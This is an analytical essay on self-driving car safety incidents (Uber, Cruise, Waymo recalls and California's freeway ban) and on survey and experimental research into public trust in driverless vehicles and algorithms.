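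Shared failures tend to come in clusters, even when the average rate is no worse. Suppose that people and automated cars both enter closed lanes one time in 1,000, and that 30 taxis pass each closure. If people's mistakes are independent, three or more of the 30 would enter the same closed lane at about one closure in 250,000. But if the software always misreads one layout of cones in 1,000, all 30 automated cars would enter whenever they met that layout. The average is the same, but workers at that closure would face all 30 cars. Real drivers' mistakes are not fully independent, because a badly placed sign can confuse many of them, but drivers differ from one another far more than copies of a program do.

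### Uber in Tempe, 2018

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and police said the test driver at the wheel had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Uber's cars had driven roughly three million test miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have a death within that distance only about 3% of the time, so one death was some evidence of a high rate. But several companies were testing cars, and the chance that at least one would have a fatal crash was higher than 3%.

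The investigation revealed much more than the arithmetic. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then about 100 meters away, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. But Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movements each time it changed the label, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to keep the car from reacting to false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

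These were design decisions, so any Uber car running the same software could have failed the same way. The problem may have gone unnoticed in earlier testing because an attentive test driver would have braked. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and the company stopped testing everywhere. It resumed nine months later with two people in each car, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving business. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

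### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but a person who had just run someone over would know not to do it. The crash exposed a dangerous gap in the software that controlled what every Cruise car did after a collision, and the company recalled that software in all 950 cars. Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving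 50,000 miles a year, would have between two and 20 such crashes a year.

The crash rate alone would not have justified stopping the service. Cruise's cars had driven about five million driverless miles. If all those miles had been in San Francisco, Waymo's current benchmark for the city would predict about two serious-injury crashes.

Cruise's account of the crash did as much damage as the crash itself. The company told reporters that the other driver had hit the woman first and that its own car had braked, but not that the car had then dragged her. The California DMV said Cruise left out that part of the video when they met the next day. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to show the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. It also concluded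 that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The consent order with NHTSA followed in 2024 and included a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

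### School buses and a child, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered software from the August 20 release until the November 5 release, so an update seems to have introduced the fault across the whole fleet.

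NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo told the agency that it had finished updating the affected cars on November 17, and it filed the recall in December. A year later NHTSA was still concerned and opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

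The inquiry will assess whether the repair was adequate. In its filing, NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This shows that the update did not solve the problem completely, though it may still have helped. Suppose there were ten incidents in the three months before the repair and 15 in the nine school months after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't work out the real rate because the total is hidden in the public filing.

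Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March. This is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating, according to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Parks, 2026).

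Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car's fast reaction prevented a much worse injury, since an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

But NHTSA also wants to know whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, the other children and the double-parked cars. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started slightly slower, at just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child. Waymo's model holds the starting speed fixed, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly. The answer matters beyond this crash because every Waymo car uses the same rules to choose its speed near a school.

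### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 it happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

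One passenger wrote that his car sped through the cones and among construction trucks while police chased it, and that he "genuinely thought we were about to die". Waymo paused freeway rides and said its cars safely navigate construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day", SFist (2026) reported.

By that measure, the failures were very rare. From April 11 to May 18, the cars would have passed about 380,000 construction zones and wrongly entered 13, or one in 29,000. But Waymo's figure isn't limited to freeways. If its cars met only 50 freeway closures a day, the failure rate would be about one in 150. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars met.

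In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 automated driving systems, all those it had that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) estimated that 100% of them had the defect, whereas recalls of mechanical parts often include many cars without one. The report said the cars sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

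The new software was supposed to recognize these zones better, give them more priority and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and public rides resumed in Phoenix on July 29, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

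The next day, police were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while workers cleared debris from a crash. A Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past the police, and an officer swerved in front of it. The June update had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A rolling police roadblock might not have met that condition.

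On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson cited the earlier restrictions and repairs that had not prevented new incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

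On November 20, Waymo issued two more recalls, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other was for entering closed freeway lanes. Ten days later, Waymo still had no permanent repair for that fault, and its remedy was to keep driverless cars off freeways.

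The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, and InsideEVs expected the newer sixth generation to be unaffected (*Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, 2026). The November recall covers both. Waymo may have included the newer cars as a precaution, but it was not ready to rule out the same weakness in them.

### Did California ignore a strong record?

There is a fair case against California's order. On surface streets, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers do, and nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. People also make dangerous mistakes around roadwork. About 900 people a year die in US work-zone crashes, nearly all of which involve only human drivers.

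The ban also has drawbacks. Waymo's freeway routes had shortened trips on the San Francisco Peninsula that used to take 45 minutes or more, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Some passengers will now ride with human drivers instead. If Waymo's safety advantage on city streets also holds on freeways, the ban will lead to some injuries that its cars would have prevented.

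But we don't know whether it does. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on surface streets, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how a Waymo car behaves at a closed freeway lane.

The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Waymo has reported 24 of these incidents, 13 in the spring and 11 in the fall. Even if we treat them as independent, this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in as many as 12% of such incidents. Several happened on the same day, and some at the same closure, so the true upper limit is probably higher. The people at greatest risk are workers on foot beside fast traffic.

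In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also weaken the record. Those changes could equally help Waymo's case, because failures from before an update may no longer matter, but the fall incidents happened after the June update.

A stronger objection is that nobody knows how often people drive into closed lanes. Perhaps 4,000 human taxi drivers would also have done it 11 times in six weeks. But seven wrong entries in one day and three at one closure look more like a shared failure than separate human mistakes. Waymo called the incidents isolated, which may be fair if it means that few trips were affected, but the word doesn't describe the cause well, since Waymo reported in June that every car had the defect.

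California also limited its order to the conditions where the problem occurred, so Waymo's cars can still use surface streets. Keeping the cars off freeways doesn't depend on their ability to recognize closures, which is in doubt because some failed to recognize that they were entering one. A narrower DMV order, such as one barring the cars only from planned closures, would still depend on that ability, because police or road crews can close a lane without warning.

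California was therefore right to give Waymo's crash record little weight in this decision. The order's weakness is that it sets no clear test for ending the ban. Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", but the DMV has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle correctly.

Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a wrong entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. They would have to be different closures, because 30 identical cars passing the same cones are closer to one test than to 30. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it could collect this evidence without putting driverless cars near road crews. Each time a specialist stopped a car from entering a closed lane, that would count as a failure.

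### When a new failure deserves weight

Most crashes should just add one to the count. A new kind of failure deserves more weight if it happens again after the company says the problem is fixed. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that an update works. If it does, there is a 5% chance of another incident in the next few months, and if it doesn't, another incident is almost certain. After one repeat, the regulator should be only 31% sure that the update works. After a second, independent repeat, that falls to about 2%. Three cars entering the same road closure on the same night would count as one repeat.

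It also matters whether the rest of the fleet would make the same mistake. Engineers can test this by replaying the sensor recordings through the software of other cars. If a damaged sensor caused the mistake, the company can repair that car and check the others for damage. If the software makes the same mistake with good sensor data, every car is likely to have the fault. The regulator then needs to know how often the fleet will meet the conditions that trigger it.

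A failure deserves more weight when it happens outside the conditions that the company has measured. Another collision at a city intersection changes little, because Waymo's record already includes many miles of that kind of driving. But millions of miles on dry streets would not have revealed the problem that led Waymo to recall both generations of its system in May 2026. The cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

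The most serious sign is that a company's reports are incomplete. A misleading report is worse than a software fault that affects one kind of situation, because it casts doubt on everything else the company has submitted, including its mileage, crash descriptions and safety case. After Cruise failed to mention the dragging, regulators had good reason to check its other reports against the original recordings. Waymo, by contrast, gave dates and counts for its freeway incidents in its filings and acknowledged that the defect affected the whole fleet. That is a reason to keep using its crash reports to judge its cars on city streets, though it doesn't make the cars safe on freeways.

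## What the public demands and why

Most Americans think a car is safer with a person at the wheel. In *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens in May which is currently safer to ride in, and 65% chose a car driven by an average person, while 7% chose a driverless car. By then Waymo's cars already had a long record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. People may not know about that record, may not believe it, or may care about things that crash rates leave out.

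### Four to five times as safe

*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, gives the best-known estimate of how safe people want self-driving cars to be. It found that people in China and South Korea wanted them to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

The researchers derived that figure from survey answers rather than asking people to name it. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Both questionnaires listed risks such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes". For each risk, people chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and worked out how low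 a risk had to be before a given share of people would accept it.

Half of the Koreans accepted about 10 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars, a ratio of about 4.5. The table gives the average ratio for acceptance rates from 30% to 80%.

| Harm | South Korea (549 people) | China (499 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
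| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu, Yang and Xu devised the method for the Chinese survey in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019), and the Korean survey reused it.

Neither sample represents its whole country, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between two deaths per million and ten. Taken literally, the answers also imply that the roads people already use are unacceptably dangerous. South Korea's actual death rate was about eight times what half of the Korean respondents would accept from human drivers, and China's was about 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents would accept. The ratio between the limits for the two kinds of car is more believable than either limit, because a tendency to choose impossibly low risks would affect both groups.

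Waymo's overall record already meets this demand for injuries. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. There are still too few deaths to make the same claim about fatal crashes. If a fivefold advantage were all people wanted, we would expect Americans to be warming to driverless taxis quickly.

### Drivers who think they are above average

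One reason people might not accept a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver is that they compare it with themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested this in three American studies in *How safe is safe enough?*. In the first, 1,745 people used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver a taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Zero meant as many accidents as the average driver, and 100 meant none. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

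The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they do, and the median answer was 66%. A high answer can be reasonable even when most people give it. In the invented city, for example, where a small share of bad drivers doubles the crash rate, everyone else could truthfully answer 50%.

The second study, of 896 people, is better evidence of overconfidence because it asked respondents to rank themselves by estimating what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, so half of the respondents put themselves in roughly the safest quarter of drivers.

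In both studies, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from a self-driving car. This could mean that people won't accept a car that drives worse than they think they do. It could also mean that some people tend to choose high values on a slider, whatever the question.

In the third study, Shariff and his coauthors tried to change people's opinion of themselves by telling half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate their abilities, including their driving. The average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. The participants who were told this demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but the safety they required of a self-driving car did not detectably change. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people demand so much of self-driving cars, as Shariff and his coauthors concede. Across the whole study, people wanted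 a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

The YouGov poll suggests the same thing. 65% of respondents thought a car driven by an average person was safer than a driverless car, and only slightly more, 72%, thought so of "a car driven by you." Most people who distrust driverless cars would therefore also trust an average driver more.

### The latest polls

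In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seventy-one percent said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, and 7% said extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the question didn't mention a company, a city or a safety record, so one person may have pictured a Waymo taxi and another a Tesla on a highway.

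People respond somewhat more favorably to other questions. In YouGov's May poll, 36% said that they had ridden in a driverless car or would definitely or probably want to, while 55% would not. Kelley Blue Book reports that 13% of the 888 adults in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organization, said they would trust a self-driving car. The share was 9% a year earlier and 15% in 2022, but changes this small may be partly due to chance.

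A growing safety record has apparently not made people more confident over the long run. In 2018, 28% of Americans told Gallup that roads would be safest if all or most cars were driverless. By October 2025 that share had fallen to 19%, James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, and the share who preferred all or mostly human-driven cars had risen from 47% to 58%. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025 among licensed drivers who know something about automation, while their comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

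Public opinion has recently shown signs of recovery. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* poll of September 2025, 19% expected driverless cars to improve road safety and 39% expected them to harm it. By May 2026 the figures were 28% and 32%. But most of Waymo's closed-lane incidents and the California freeway ban came after the May poll.

Understanding the technology doesn't seem to bring trust either. The research firm J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier. The firm's trust index stayed at 39 out of 100, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*.

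Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In another British poll, YouGov found that 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver if price and convenience were the same. A poll on the London Datastore found that 29% of Londoners supported driverless taxis in the city and 42% opposed them.

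When pollsters ask people what worries them, they mostly name particular failures. Among Londoners, 48% mentioned how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. In YouGov's American poll, 59% named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, and 53% named difficulty with unexpected situations. A crash rate addresses these worries only indirectly. Someone who hears that the car has 82% fewer injury crashes still won't know what it will do when a police officer waves it to a stop.

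### People who have taken a ride

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew's poll, 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of others. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 72% of past riders would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of others.

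Nobody assigned these people to take a ride, so we can't conclude that riding changed their minds. According to Batur and Pendyala, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65. People with graduate degrees were about six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree, and men were more than twice as likely as women. The same groups tend to be more comfortable with the technology anyway.

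Self-selection could explain the whole gap. About 7% of the adults surveyed had taken a ride, and about 25% of all adults were comfortable with riding alone. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already comfortable would have to be about eight times as likely as others to try a ride for 72% of riders to be comfortable. That difference is large, but smaller than the one between age groups. Riding probably does reassure some people, though these polls can't show how many.

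The number of riders is also uncertain. Pew found that 5% of adults ride in driverless cars, but Gallup had found 10% four months earlier. Some people may be counting a trip in a car with supervised automation or a short shuttle ride.

Comparing cities avoids part of the self-selection problem, since few people choose where to live based on the taxis available. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in places where Waymo operates said the safety of driverless technology concerned them more than the risk of harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day might account for some of that difference. But Waymo chose its cities, and people in San Francisco probably differed from other Americans before the company arrived.

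### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Laboratory experiments can separate cause from selection. The most influential ones on this subject are in *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants forecast how well business students had done in their degree, or how many airline passengers each US state had, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, and others saw how their own had. Participants then chose whether to bet their bonus on the model or on a person.

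People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Preferring the human forecasts meant accepting 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. This tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person, is called algorithm aversion.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way toward the advice and the second moved 30%. The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose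 between its answer and their own. National security professionals did not show the preference, and they were less accurate because they discounted the algorithm's advice.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst's experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform were also much more willing to use it than those who had. Seeing errors puts people off, and being overruled by a machine seems to bother them more than taking its advice.

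If this carries over to driving, regular passengers should judge driverless cars differently from people who know them only from the news. Passengers see hundreds of uneventful miles and perhaps an awkward stop, while people who rely on the news see almost nothing but errors. But the experiments were about forecasting, where a wrong answer costs a few dollars, so they are only indirect evidence about a machine that could injure someone.

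People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over it. In a follow-up, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his coauthors let some participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. About three quarters chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong, and people who had already ridden in one wanted this just as much. Giving passengers manual control of a driverless taxi would bring back the problem of inattentive supervisors.

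### Why patients resist medical AI

Patients' objections are partly different. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered business students a free assessment of their stress levels. 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the students heard that both had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. Unlike most studies in this field, this one measured a decision about a service that people could use.

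The researchers attribute the difference to "uniqueness neglect", patients' worry that a program will treat them as an average case and miss whatever is unusual about them. In further experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted the program more. Resistance faded when the care was tailored to the patient, or when the program only advised a doctor who made the decision.

That last result fits the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which a radiologist read every scan and very few women opted out. The number was also low because the trial included women unless they objected, and most people go along with the default. A hospital would therefore learn little from the trial about whether patients would consent to autonomous diagnosis.

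Passengers have less reason to think that their trip is unique, but they may still have a similar worry about unusual events on the road. 53% of Americans told YouGov that driverless taxis would struggle with unexpected situations.

### Who gets the blame

Public reaction to a crash depends on whom people hold responsible. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each crash, either a person or a machine was driving, and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the person more than the machine.

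The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe looks much like this. The software and the test driver both failed, but prosecutors charged only the driver. Companies that sell supervised automation may benefit from the same tendency to blame the person, because there is always someone at the wheel.

When a car has no human driver, as with a driverless taxi, people seem to judge the machine more harshly than they would a person. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared an automated car with a human driver who made the same mistake. People blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated car more throughout. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and others, which found that people judged crashes more severe and less acceptable if a self-driving car was involved.

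People can blame a driverless car even when it wasn't at fault. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, described crashes that were another driver's fault. People held the maker of the automated car more liable for the damage than they held a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. The automated car caught their attention, so they more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash. Waymo's cars don't seem to have been the main cause of most of their crashes, but a news story about any of those crashes could still damage the company's reputation.

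### Dread, novelty and the news

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic began studying why people fear some risks more than others. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he showed that two qualities explain much of the pattern. One is dread, which is high when people feel they have no control or when an accident could be catastrophic. The other is how unknown the risk is, which depends on whether it is new and whether people can see and understand it. Nuclear power scored high on both, while driving scored low, although it killed far more people. Experts' ratings of risk followed the yearly number of deaths, but ordinary people's ratings followed these qualities, especially dread. The more people dreaded a risk, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

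Removing the driver moves a taxi ride toward the feared end of both scales. The passenger has no control, the technology is new, and a software fault or a hacker could affect thousands of cars at once. This may be why 71% of the Americans in YouGov's May poll wanted more regulation of driverless cars. It might also explain why people have become more comfortable with automated trains but not with driverless taxis, since trains run on tracks and passengers never controlled them.

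Slovic also argued that people can take an accident as a signal of what else might go wrong. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little public alarm if everyone understands how it happened, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause much more. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but transformed the industry.

Driverless cars make alarming errors that no sensible person would. In 2023, a Cruise car drove away with a person trapped underneath. Few drivers can imagine doing that, though most can imagine glancing at a phone and hitting the car in front. Errors like the Cruise car's leave people unsure what a driverless car will do next, even if its crash rate is low.

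News coverage makes such errors seem more common than they are. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and as Shariff and colleagues point out, none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as the Uber crash. Coverage can even make driverless cars seem more dangerous than human drivers when they are safer. Suppose the national news covers all three of Waymo's serious crashes but only one in 100 serious crashes by human drivers. People would have had 58 serious crashes over the same distance, so a viewer would hear of about five driverless crashes for every human one.

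Americans became more afraid of self-driving cars after the Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash in March 2018. AAA found that the share who would be too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The timing is consistent with the crashes causing the increase, but two polls can't prove it.

Promises of safety may make the reaction worse. Shariff and colleagues describe research on "betrayal aversion", which is anger at harm from something that was supposed to protect people. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) offered people a choice of two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of failing. The other had a 1% chance of failing, but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People chose the first, though it was twice as likely to leave them unprotected. A company that advertises its car mainly as a safety device invites the same anger when the car first kills someone.

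### What changes people's minds

Shariff's attempt to correct overconfidence had no detectable effect on what people demanded of self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues partly tested whether better safety statistics work. They asked South Korean students to imagine a taxi ride and rate their reactions from 1 to 10. Some imagined a human driver of average safety, others imagined a self-driving taxi that was equally safe, and a later group imagined one that was five times as safe.

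| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Trust | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The fivefold safety advantage restored most of the lost trust and about two thirds of the lost willingness to ride. It removed only about a third of the extra fear, which suggests that people can accept a statistic and still be afraid.

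The researchers found no significant difference in willingness to ride between the human driver and the safer taxi, and they took this as support for their "four to five times" figure. A sample of about 250 students is too small to support that conclusion. Based on their published results, the remaining gap could be as large as 1.25 points, not much smaller than the gap of about 1.5 points when the two taxis were equally safe. The last group also took part in a separate survey, so participants were not randomly assigned to the claims they saw.

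A larger experiment on medicine did assign the claims at random. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses from Americans choosing between an imaginary AI clinic and a human specialist. When their family doctor said the AI was proven more accurate, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%. If half would otherwise have chosen the AI, about 60% now would. When the doctor instead recommended the AI as the established choice, the odds rose by 25%, which would bring the share to about 56%. A reassurance that trained counselors would listen to the patient raised the odds about as much as the recommendation did.

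So evidence and endorsement both help, but neither persuades most skeptics. One poll suggests that even perfect safety would not be enough. In a March 2026 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, 12% of respondents chose a "100 percent safe" robotaxi and 56% chose a human driver, according to Techyes. Some probably didn't believe the robotaxi would be that safe. Others may have had different concerns. In YouGov's poll, 59% listed job losses among the disadvantages of driverless taxis, and 49% listed the lack of human assistance.

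Explanations have mixed effects. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people think they understand how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but mostly can't explain it when asked. People were more willing to use a diagnostic program when given a short description of how it reaches its diagnosis. An online advertisement for a skin cancer app also drew more clicks when it included such a description.

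The wording of a car's messages affects how people drive and how they feel. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking. Drivers preferred a message that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with it than with one that only announced the braking. They drove most safely when they heard both messages, but they also had more negative feelings.

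The evidence that taking a ride increases trust is weaker. For *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018), Xu, Zhang and colleagues took 300 Chinese students for a ride in an automated test car, and the students reported somewhat more trust afterwards. But students may answer politely after a free ride from a researcher, and people who volunteer for such a ride are probably already curious. A better experiment would pick city residents at random, offer half of them free rides, and survey everyone some months later, including those who declined.

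In most of these studies, people learned the safety figure from a researcher or an imaginary doctor, who had nothing to sell. Most people who hear about Waymo's record hear about it from Waymo or from news reports quoting the company, so the same figure may persuade fewer of them.

### What people say and what they do

Survey answers are poor guides to the risks that people will take in practice. Someone who tells a pollster that they would never ride in a driverless car may still take one if it is raining and the car is three minutes away. The South Korean respondents, for example, rejected a level of danger that they live with every day.

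Use of driverless taxis is high and growing. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tens of thousands of people signed up before the company opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

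These figures are consistent with the polls, because a taxi company can thrive even if most people refuse to ride. If each passenger took four rides a month, 1.5 million rides could come from only about 380,000 passengers, or 1% of California's population. In Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's biggest markets, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that the cars were safe, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

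Riding in a driverless car doesn't prove that the passenger thinks it's safer, either. When YouGov asked Americans about the advantages of driverless taxis, 45% mentioned not having to tip and 34% mentioned the lack of social interaction, but only 17% mentioned fewer accidents.

Ridership in 2026 seems to have depended more on convenience than on bad news. After the closed-lane incidents in the spring, Waymo paused its freeway rides, and its California trips fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August. Once freeway rides resumed, trips rose to a record of about 357,000 a week in September. Passengers who had been frightened off would probably have taken longer to come back. Hubbard also thinks the pause explains the dip, but the data can't rule out other causes, and they end before California's ban in November.

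The most useful measure of behavior would come from an app that offers driverless and human-driven cars with the same price and wait. If the company published how often passengers turned down the driverless car, and whether they did so more often after a crash, we could see how much safety they are willing to trade for convenience.

Ridership doesn't measure the views of people outside the car, such as a cyclist in the next lane, who can't opt out the way a passenger can by canceling the ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, only 22% of Americans were comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle, and three in four thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation.

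## Whether machines should face a higher standard

Most Americans think an average driver is safer than a driverless car, but nobody measures people's crash rates before giving them a license. Britain's practical driving test takes about 40 minutes. A learner ten times as likely to crash as the average driver would have a better than 99.9% chance of finishing it without crashing.

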